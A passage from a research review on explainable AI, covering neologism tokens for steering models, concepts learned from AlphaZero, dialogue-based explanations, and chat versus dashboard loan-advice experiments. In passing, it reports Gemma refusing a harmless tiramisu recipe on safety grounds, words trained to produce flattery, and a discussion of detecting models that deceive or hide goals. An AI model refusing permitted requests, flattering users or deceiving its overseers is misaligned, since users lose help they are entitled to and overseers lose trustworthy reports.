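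The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. A player who learned only that AlphaZero often rejects the natural move could also have scored higher in the third phase. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that champions look for unusual ideas all the time and so are harder to prime than weaker players. That may be true in their own games, but these players missed three quarters of AlphaZero's moves in the first phase and may have needed the hint. The researchers could have had some grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles before the final test, as they did with the student programs. Without that comparison, the study shows that four exceptional players got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after seeing a dozen or so examples each, but not that they learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues reasonably call it a proof of concept.

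### Are existing words really too few?

Schut and colleagues wrote that the concept behind the bishop puzzle seems to involve using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, often by improving the placement of pieces. This description would fit many good chess plans, and they warn that their descriptions may not capture the concept fully. A vague description can mean either that the language has no suitable words or that the writers haven't found them.

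Other work on chess suggests that the second possibility deserves more attention. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) asked language models why an engine preferred one move to another, then tested whether the features they named also separated good continuations from bad ones in positions the models hadn't seen. Claude Fable 5 scored 3% when asked directly, often naming accidental details such as the squares the queens stood on. It scored 30% when it first built up general rules and tested them on 200,000 positions. These rules mostly combined familiar ideas, such as material, king safety and weak pawns. Existing vocabulary therefore captured much more after a systematic search for the right combination, though a score of 30% still leaves plenty unexplained. The test also measures only whether a rule picks out good positions, not whether the engine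 uses it.

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, had language models describe a chess engine's plans in words and gave the descriptions to other language models playing from the same positions. The descriptions helped, but usually less than the engine's own list of moves and replies. Just naming the relevant ideas, such as a fork, generally helped little. Some of the plan was lost when it was put into words, even when the ideas in it were familiar.

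Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that existing words may be able to describe any concept if the description is long enough, but they argue that long descriptions are impractical. If people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one, they would find it hard to talk about houseboats. This is a good reason to coin words, but it is a weaker claim than the one in their title. They add that a new word should not be so exact that nobody needs it or so broad that it conveys nothing, and that an unfamiliar word reminds people not to assume they already know what it means.

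### Adding a word to a model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim also propose a way to create such words. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for every token it can read. They add a new token, w, with its own embedding, E_w, and put it into ordinary prompts. Each training example has a prompt x containing the new word, an answer y₁ that shows the intended meaning, and an answer y₂ that doesn't. Training then looks for

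the E_w that minimises the average of L(x, y₁, y₂)

where the loss L is lower when the model favours y₁ over y₂. Only E_w changes. In Mistral 7B, a model with about seven billion parameters, that means adjusting 4,096 numbers. A prompt without the new word gets exactly the same treatment as before, and a user can combine the word with any others.

In their first example, they asked Google's Gemma to "ensure" that its answers were between 400 and 600 words, or between 600 and 1,000, and it never succeeded on the test questions. They then replaced "ensure" with a new word, which they had trained on answers that did and didn't obey such limits. Many more answers then had the right length.

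The second example is a word for diversity. When asked repeatedly for a whole number from 1 to 9, Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7. If the correct number is picked at random, Gemma therefore has only about a 20% chance of finding it in 100 guesses. Guessing evenly would give

1 − (8/9)¹⁰ ≈ 69%

after only ten. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained a new word on successive answers from a stronger model, each meant to differ from the earlier ones. With this word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses varied far more, and its chance of finding the number rose sharply.

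Both words teach the model something people already understand. A third experiment starts from the model's own standard instead. Gemma scored its own answers, and the researchers trained a word on the difference between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring ones. Gemma wrote an enthusiastic recipe when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this new sense, and refused on safety grounds when asked for one that was extremely "not good". Its average scores were 3.8 out of 5 for the "good" answers and 3.2 for the "not good" ones, so the word captured some of its standard. A reader can learn from this that Gemma gives refusals low scores, but could also have learned it by looking through the scores.

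### Asking the model for a definition

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues later asked a newer Gemma model to explain new words it had learned only from examples of their use (*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, 2025). For a word trained on deliberately wrong answers, the model described "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers" and compared the answers to a digital shrug.

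Gemini, a stronger model, wrote each definition from Gemma's answers to a questionnaire about the new word. These definitions could be made up, so the researchers replaced the word in the prompt with its definition and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. In the table, 0% is Gemma's normal behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

| What the word was for | New word | Definition | Best one-word synonym |
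|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |

The definitions generally worked well, but a high score doesn't guarantee that a definition is right. The definition of the word for wrong answers was an instruction to reply with a random word or string of characters. Gibberish and a fluent answer with a false date are both wrong, so a test that scores only wrongness can't show which of them the word means.

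Some of the synonyms worked for no reason a person could see. Hewitt and colleagues call these machine-only synonyms. Gemma once suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median length of a Gemini model's answers fell from 37 to 4. A definition in a model's account of itself can therefore control the model reliably and still mislead the reader.

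*Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (Park, Ramamurthi and Terry, 2025) compared new words with plain instructions in Mistral. When the goal was short answers, the two methods did about equally well, at 53 and 55 words. When the goal was answers suited to children, the instruction scored 6.9 out of 10 and the new word 6.1. When asked to define the children's word, Mistral sometimes produced made-up words such as "poornessily", which Park and colleagues suspect were failed attempts to write the new word. New words may therefore add little where a good description already exists.

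Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word to mean answers to which a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than it does to a reference answer. No English word means this. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when its prompt contained five examples instead. So Gemma learned something about the Gemini model's standard, but nobody tested whether a person could learn it too.

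### Examples, correction and definitions

People often learn a word from a definition, and models can too. *Concept Tokens* (2026) trains a new token on text about its subject, such as the Wikipedia article on the Eiffel Tower with the token in place of the name. But a definition can convey only what its words express. If the existing words are inexact, a learner also needs examples, including near misses, and feedback on their mistakes. The grandmasters had examples and could compare their moves with AlphaZero's, but they had only one round of this and couldn't try another move and see AlphaZero's reply.

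One case from medicine includes both a description and examples. In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict patients' survival from microscope images of their tumours. To interpret the model, they had a computer group similar patches of the images. The group most strongly linked to high predicted risk showed small clusters of tumour cells next to fat, which they named the tumour–adipose feature. According to the review *SARIFA and Lipid Metabolic Reprogramming in Prostate Cancer*, pathologists from outside the project could later score this feature themselves.

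People apparently learned the concept from a new name, a rough description and a set of pictures. But the concept may not have been unique to the model. In *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker*, Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues (2024) compared it with a similar pattern that pathologists had noticed independently. Some concepts that seem unique to a model may be ones that people could easily see but hadn't yet looked for.

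### Does using the word amount to understanding it?

Someone who has read about "lack" can use it to get short answers from Gemma. It would be odd to say that they understand what "lack" means to the model, since they have only learned what effect the word has. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim count a new word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful, for example to control the model. This criterion seems to treat knowing a word's effect as understanding the word.

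They could reply, like philosophers who identify meaning with use, that understanding a word means being able to use it skilfully. This is a good reply, but it requires more of the user than they have tested. A person who has mastered a word can recognise new cases, reject near misses, notice when somebody else misuses it and anticipate what it will mean in a new phrase. Getting one effect from one prompt doesn't demonstrate any of these abilities. The experiments with new words required the models, not people, to apply the word to new questions and combine it with other words.

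The grandmasters showed more of the relevant skill, because they had to find moves in positions they hadn't seen. But they never had to say which puzzles shared a concept, as a sorting task would have required, so nobody knows whether they could recognise a shared concept.

A similar experiment could test whether people can learn the word for answers to which Gemini assigns high probability. Volunteers would see pairs of answers, guess which one the word applies to, and learn whether they were right. A control group would get random feedback. If the first group did better on new pairs, its members would have learned to apply a concept that English has no word for, even if they couldn't define it. They still wouldn't know whether that concept had influenced any particular output. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim acknowledge that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness.

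### Who could learn this way?

Schut and colleagues deliberately chose chess champions. They reasoned that only people who already know almost everything humans know about the game could grasp an idea just beyond that knowledge, and that other players might need a different kind of teaching. Their results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary players, and weaker still about people with no training in a model's subject. The pathologists' case suggests that ordinary professional expertise can be enough to learn a concept when the concept is visible and somebody has found a rough description of it.

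A loan officer might learn one of SmartCredit's patterns in the same way, by guessing past applicants' scores and checking her guesses against the actual scores. She would see her mistakes at once, but she would need the borrowers' later repayment records to tell whether the pattern was a sound reason to refuse anyone.

Lucie has much less reason to learn a concept that only the model has. She would have to study dozens of other people's applications to learn something she may need only once, and she could find out what to change from a counterfactual instead. But if the bank refused her because of a pattern that nobody there could describe, it couldn't justify the refusal to her. Naming the pattern wouldn't help unless somebody could also explain why it should count against her.

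## Is understanding better built in dialogue than delivered in one piece?

Lucie took her letter to mean that a clean payment record would bring her to 595, when the right answer was 590. The bank could have prevented this mistake in the letter only by foreseeing it. Someone going through the letter with her could have heard her say 595 and corrected it at once. For reasons like this, several groups of researchers think that AI systems should explain themselves in dialogue. So far, there is better evidence that people like such dialogues than that they learn more from them.

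### Monitoring and scaffolding

Rohlfing, Cimiano and colleagues (2020) argue in *Explanation as a Social Practice* that the explainer and the audience construct an explanation together. They don't think it is enough to hand over information, even if it is personalised. A profile of someone's job and expertise, drawn up in advance, can't show what that person has understood five minutes into a conversation. The question can also change, because people often discover what they don't know while someone is explaining something else.

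An explainer can build understanding in dialogue through monitoring and scaffolding. Monitoring means checking what the other person has grasped, and scaffolding means adjusting the help to fit. The term "scaffolding" comes from research on how adults help children with tasks slightly too hard for them. The adult does the parts the child can't yet do, and gives less help as the child improves.

Suppose an adviser at the bank asks Lucie what she expects to score once the late payments drop off her record. Lucie says 595. The adviser sees from this which sum Lucie has done, which is monitoring. The adviser tells her that the 45 is an average, and that at her present income a clean record would add only 40. This is scaffolding, because the adviser corrects the mistake without going on to explain Shapley values. The adviser then mentions that the successful applicant scored 620, and asks how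 much that applicant's income would add to a clean record. Lucie works out for herself that it would add 30, more than the 25 in the letter. She now wonders, for the first time, how small a rise in income would give her the last five points.

Rohlfing and colleagues also give a formal sketch of the process. In slightly simplified notation, C(t) is what the audience understands at time t, G(t) is what the explainer wants them to understand, and M(C(t)) is the explainer's estimate of C(t). The explainer tries to reduce

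the difference between G(t) and M(C(t))

The explainer can't observe C(t) and has to infer it from answers, questions and expressions. If Lucie had only nodded, the adviser might have concluded that she understood, even though she still believed in 595. Rohlfing and colleagues leave open how a computer should estimate C(t) or measure the difference.

The best evidence Rohlfing and colleagues cite for monitoring is an experiment by Clark and Krych, in which pairs who couldn't monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. But the task wasn't explanation, and Rohlfing and colleagues say such findings still need to be verified for explanatory dialogue. They also stress that people bring social roles and expectations to a conversation. A customer, for example, may not want to admit to her bank that she doesn't understand. A machine could have an advantage here, since students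 in another study they cite asked more questions when learning with a robot than with a human teacher.

### Social explainable AI

These ideas led to a meeting in Japan in 2023 and then to an open-access book, *Social explainable AI* (2026), edited by Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues. They define social explainable AI as systems that interact with users in a way that lets the explanation adapt to them step by step, as the context unfolds, with both the person and the AI taking an active part. The book proposes three dimensions for such systems, and talks at the meeting, summarised by Främling, Lim and Rohlfing (2023), in *Social Explainable AI*, illustrate them:

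- **Incrementality.** Each contribution builds on earlier ones. A system that has justified its choice of a car could go on to answer "Why not that one?" and "What if?"
- **Multimodality.** People explain with gestures, gaze and tone as well as words. One talk showed a video of someone explaining a board game, in which the listener's non-verbal signals influenced how the explanation continued.
- **Patternedness.** Conversations follow familiar patterns with set roles. A parent reading a picture book points, asks what something is, names it and confirms the child's answer. Because the child knows the pattern, only the name is new.

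A typed chat about a loan has little of the second dimension, since the software can't see the applicant frown. Close monitoring could also be misused, because a lender that knew exactly what an applicant had failed to notice could steer her away from it. Alpsancar and Klenk's chapter in the book, *The Risk of Manipulation and Deception in sXAI*, covers this subject.

### A language model as the explainer

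*Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model can monitor and scaffold. Its 277 participants each chatted with Llama 3.1 for up to 15 minutes about the board game Quarto, the formation of black holes or the stages of sleep. For about half of them, the instructions only told the model to act as an explainer. For the others, the instructions also defined monitoring and scaffolding and told the model to use both.

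Participants rated their own comprehension before and after the chat. Afterwards they also answered 14 comprehension questions and five questions that tested whether they could apply what they had learned.

| Measure | Simple instructions | Monitoring and scaffolding |
|---|---|---|
| Own comprehension before, from 1 to 5 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Own comprehension after | 3.7 | 3.8 |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 75.1% | 74.6% |
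| Application questions answered correctly | 67.0% | 69.5% |
| How far the model built the explanation with them, from 1 to 5 | 3.7 | 4.1 |

With the longer instructions, the model checked people's knowledge more often, and people sent more messages and did more of the explaining themselves. They noticed the difference, as the last row shows, but they didn't learn detectably more. With roughly 138 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +3 points on comprehension and from −3 to +8 on application. A modest benefit for application is still possible.

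Fichtel and colleagues point out that with the longer instructions, more people did very well on comprehension and more did badly. They take this as a sign that the method helped some participants, but by the same reasoning it presumably harmed others. The spread of scores was also only slightly wider, with a standard deviation of 16.6 points instead of 15.6.

The model's scaffolding was erratic. In 14 of the dialogues with longer instructions, participants indicated that they hadn't understood something. On a standard readability index, the model's later explanations became about 15% easier to read for sleep and 14% easier for black holes, but 38% harder for Quarto. Simpler sentences are only one kind of scaffolding, and an example might help a confused Quarto player more. But the researchers also read nine dialogues more closely and found that the model adapted only superficially.

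The study can't show whether a dialogue works better than a page of text, because every participant had a dialogue. The topics also suited the model. Llama was trained on a great deal of text about black holes, but no textbook describes how SmartCredit weighs late payments.

People also may not use chatbots the way this research assumes. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (2026) cites work suggesting that users often rephrase a request until they get the output they want, which is hardly building an understanding together. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that users in everyday chats made about 1.6 to 2.5 times as many constructive contributions, depending on the setting, when the model gave at least one scaffolded reply. The analysis accounted for differences in how users framed their requests, but curious users may still draw more helpful replies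 from a model.

### Chat or dashboard?

To isolate the effect of conversation, an experimenter should give everyone the same explanations and vary only how people get them. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* reports such an experiment. Gaole He and two colleagues had 306 people judge ten loan applications, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. One group got no explanations. The other groups could all use the same five explanation methods, including SHAP, a what-if tool for editing the application, and a method that finds the smallest change that would reverse the AI's advice.

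The dashboard group opened these methods from a menu. A second group chose questions from buttons in a chat. A third group had a chat that also directed them to the three factors they had given as reasons for their own decision, a simple form of monitoring. The last group typed whatever they liked to GPT-4, which ran the methods and put the results into words.

| Explanations | Accuracy | Agreed with the AI | Kept a correct answer when the AI was wrong | Average time |
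|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 74% | 57% | 22 min |
| Dashboard | 65% | 86% | 29% | 34 min |
| Chat with buttons | 67% | 89% | 23% | 52 min |
| Chat directed to the user's reasons | 64% | 85% | 26% | 45 min |
| Chat with GPT-4 | 63% | 89% | 11% | 62 min |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and every group would have done better by copying the AI. The fourth column shows why more agreement didn't help much. People who had rightly disagreed with the AI kept their answer more than half the time without explanations, but only about one time in nine with GPT-4, significantly less often than with the dashboard. Explanations had some benefit when people were wrong and the AI was right. These people switched to the correct answer 35% of the time without explanations and 60% of the time with the button chat.

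The researchers claim in their abstract that conversation can improve understanding, but their own test found no significant difference between the dashboard and the two button chats. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than all three on the one objective measure of understanding. However, that measure is flawed because it compared the factors people gave for their own decisions with the factors that mattered most to the AI. Someone who saw that the AI relied on a bad factor, and sensibly ignored it, would have scored lower.

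He et al. suspect that fluent conversation strengthens the illusion of explanatory depth. The results fit that explanation, but people who had spent an hour on the study may also have been too tired to challenge the AI.

Other comparisons add little to this:

- *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026) also reports more agreement with the AI and no gain in accuracy over a dashboard, this time for detecting cyberattacks on drones. But its agreement rates (0.74, 0.86 and 0.89) are identical to three of those in the loan study. Until someone explains the coincidence, it would be unwise to count this as independent confirmation.
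- In *Explainability Assistant* (2026), three experts answered questions about a model of energy use, getting 100% right with a chat and 93% with a dashboard. Each expert answered five questions per interface, so the difference is a single answer. All three gave the chat top marks for wanting to use it again.
- *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026) cites earlier evidence that conversation helps people answer questions about a model faster and understand it better. If people can use the chat during such a test, though, their speed shows how easily they can look things up, and not what they would know without it.

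### When the model is the teacher

In these experiments, the chatbot explained something other than itself. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, want language models to explain themselves to people. They define agentic interpretability as a process in which a model takes the initiative in helping someone understand it over several turns of conversation. It forms a mental model of the person, including what they know and where they are confused, which helps the person form a better mental model of the system.

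One hypothetical example is a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might find that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positional play, then set puzzles just beyond the player's ability, perhaps with a new word for the idea behind them. The player could ask questions and try other moves, which the grandmasters in Schut and colleagues' experiment couldn't do. In a second hypothetical example, researchers would alter part of a model's internal computation while asking it to describe what has changed, much as neurosurgeons talk to patients who are awake during brain surgery.

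Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a conversation covers only what comes up, so it may miss important behaviour that a systematic study of the model's internals would find. The method also works only if the model cooperates. To detect deception or hidden goals, they recommend inspecting the internals. They think a deceptive model might still contradict itself under long questioning, especially if researchers were altering its activations at the same time.

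Kim and colleagues also concede that models have little insight into why they behave as they do. This is a more basic problem than deception, because a teacher who doesn't know the subject can't teach it, however well they know the student. Claude's account of carrying the 1 would have been wrong whether it was adapted for a child or a mathematician. Kim and colleagues reply that the person and the model can discover the answer together. The person proposes a new input, the model responds, and both revise their ideas. This is a good answer for questions about behaviour, but the evidence then comes from the model's responses to new inputs, not from what it tells the person about itself.

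The last difficulty is evaluation. The user's replies are part of the method, and no two users reply alike, so nobody can repeat a conversation exactly or easily tell what made it work. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". They suggest testing whether people can predict the model's judgements in new cases, and using language models in place of people during development. The prediction test is sound, but replacing people with language models is risky because simulators have predicted people's answers poorly.

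An experiment can partly get around this entanglement. An experimenter can't rerun Lucie's conversation, but can randomly assign some people to a conversation and others to a written explanation, then give everyone the same test. A third group could read transcripts of the first group's conversations. If the readers did as well as those who took part, the benefit would come from what was said, and if they did worse, it would come from taking part, as the theory of joint construction predicts.

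### The clinic's score

Pafla and colleagues object to explaining chatbots through surrogates such as features and graphs. They think a system is explainable when people can act on it, predict the effect and check whether they were right. Good explanations therefore give people something to do besides reading.

Their example is a clinic that has to decide which patients with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. It uses a score based on an ECG, which records the heart's electrical activity, and on troponin, a protein in the blood that indicates damage to the heart:

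score = 1.0 (abnormal ECG) + 1.0 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (age over 65) − 1.0 (clear non-cardiac cause)

Each item counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it isn't, and a patient with a score of 2 or more goes on the fast track. A nurse enters the details of a patient over 65 with an abnormal ECG, no clear non-cardiac cause and a pending troponin result. The score is 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.5, so the patient waits. Then the laboratory reports raised troponin. The nurse changes that one entry, the score rises to 2.5, and the patient goes on the fast track. When a doctor asks why, the nurse can point to the ECG and the troponin.

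The clinic later adds a chatbot. Given the same information, it recommends the fast track. The doctor asks what would reverse this, and it replies that a normal troponin result and a less worrying ECG could. She asks what would happen if only the troponin were normal. It answers that this depends on the overall picture, but that it would still lean towards the fast track. Each reply sounds reasonable, but the doctor can't tell from them which change would reverse the advice, and the chatbot may not behave as it predicts.

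The contrast is convincing, but even this simple score can mislead. Age never changes the decision, because an abnormal ECG and raised troponin together score exactly 2, a patient over 65 with only one of them reaches 1.5 at most, and a clear non-cardiac cause keeps everyone below 2. A nurse who reads the formula would naturally assume that age sometimes matters, and might tell an older patient that her age helped put her on the fast track. Trying all 16 combinations of entries would correct this belief, which supports Pafla and colleagues' emphasis on acting and checking. The example also shows that people can act on a rule without understanding it.

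### Explaining the model, or making it easier to work with?

Learning to work with the clinic's score is the same as learning how it decides, because the entries and their weights are the whole system. With more complex systems, people can learn the first without the second. If Lucie had a web page where she could change her income and payment record, she would learn how SmartCredit's output depends on them, but nothing about its 150,000 connections. That is enough for her, but not for an engineer who has to repair SmartCredit.

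Pafla and colleagues limit their claim to everyday use, so this doesn't count against it. Another of their examples is more troubling. In a clinic's waiting room, a screen starts calling patients out of order. An AI assistant displays reasons such as "higher risk", but people keep arguing and the queue breaks down. A clerk then announces that there has been a bus accident, that the next two calls will be emergencies, and that number 10 will follow, and everyone sits down again. Pafla and colleagues call the clerk's announcement a public explanation because it restores an order that people can follow and check.

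But the queue would have re-formed just as quickly if the clerk had invented the accident. The patients could check that number 10 came third, but not why two others had gone first. An explanation can therefore get people working together again without being true. Similarly, a bank could show applicants a score with four adjustable entries while a different model made the decisions. To rule this out, Pafla and colleagues' account needs to require faithfulness, though only about inputs and outputs, so that changing an entry changes the real decision in the way the display shows.

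The loan experiment also suggests that giving people something to act on isn't enough. Everyone who got explanations had a what-if tool, and the explanations still made them less likely to keep a correct answer. They may not have used the tool much, since the chat groups had to look at only two kinds of explanation per application. Even if they had, they couldn't have judged whether the AI's advice was right just from knowing what would change it.

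One lesson for designers is that a chatbot should answer "what if" questions by rerunning the system with the change, and should show the result separately from its own commentary. The clinic could do this with its chatbot by keeping the patient's details in fixed fields, changing only the troponin entry, and asking for a recommendation 20 times with each value. If the chatbot recommended the fast track 19 times with raised troponin and 18 times with normal troponin, the doctor would know that troponin hardly affected the chatbot's recommendation, and she might reasonably stop using it.

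Software can also monitor some of a reader's understanding without guessing at their state of mind. Before showing Lucie the effect of a clean record, the page could ask her to predict it. If she entered 595, she would learn from the answer that she had misread the letter, and the bank would find out that its letter was misleading. Kim and colleagues also suggest a written summary at the end of a conversation, which is useful because Lucie may need to show the explanation to a lawyer or regulator who wasn't there.

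The page's designer decides what its users can discover. Lucie would never find a hidden penalty on her district if the page let her change only her income and payment record, but she could find it in a minute if she could also change her address.
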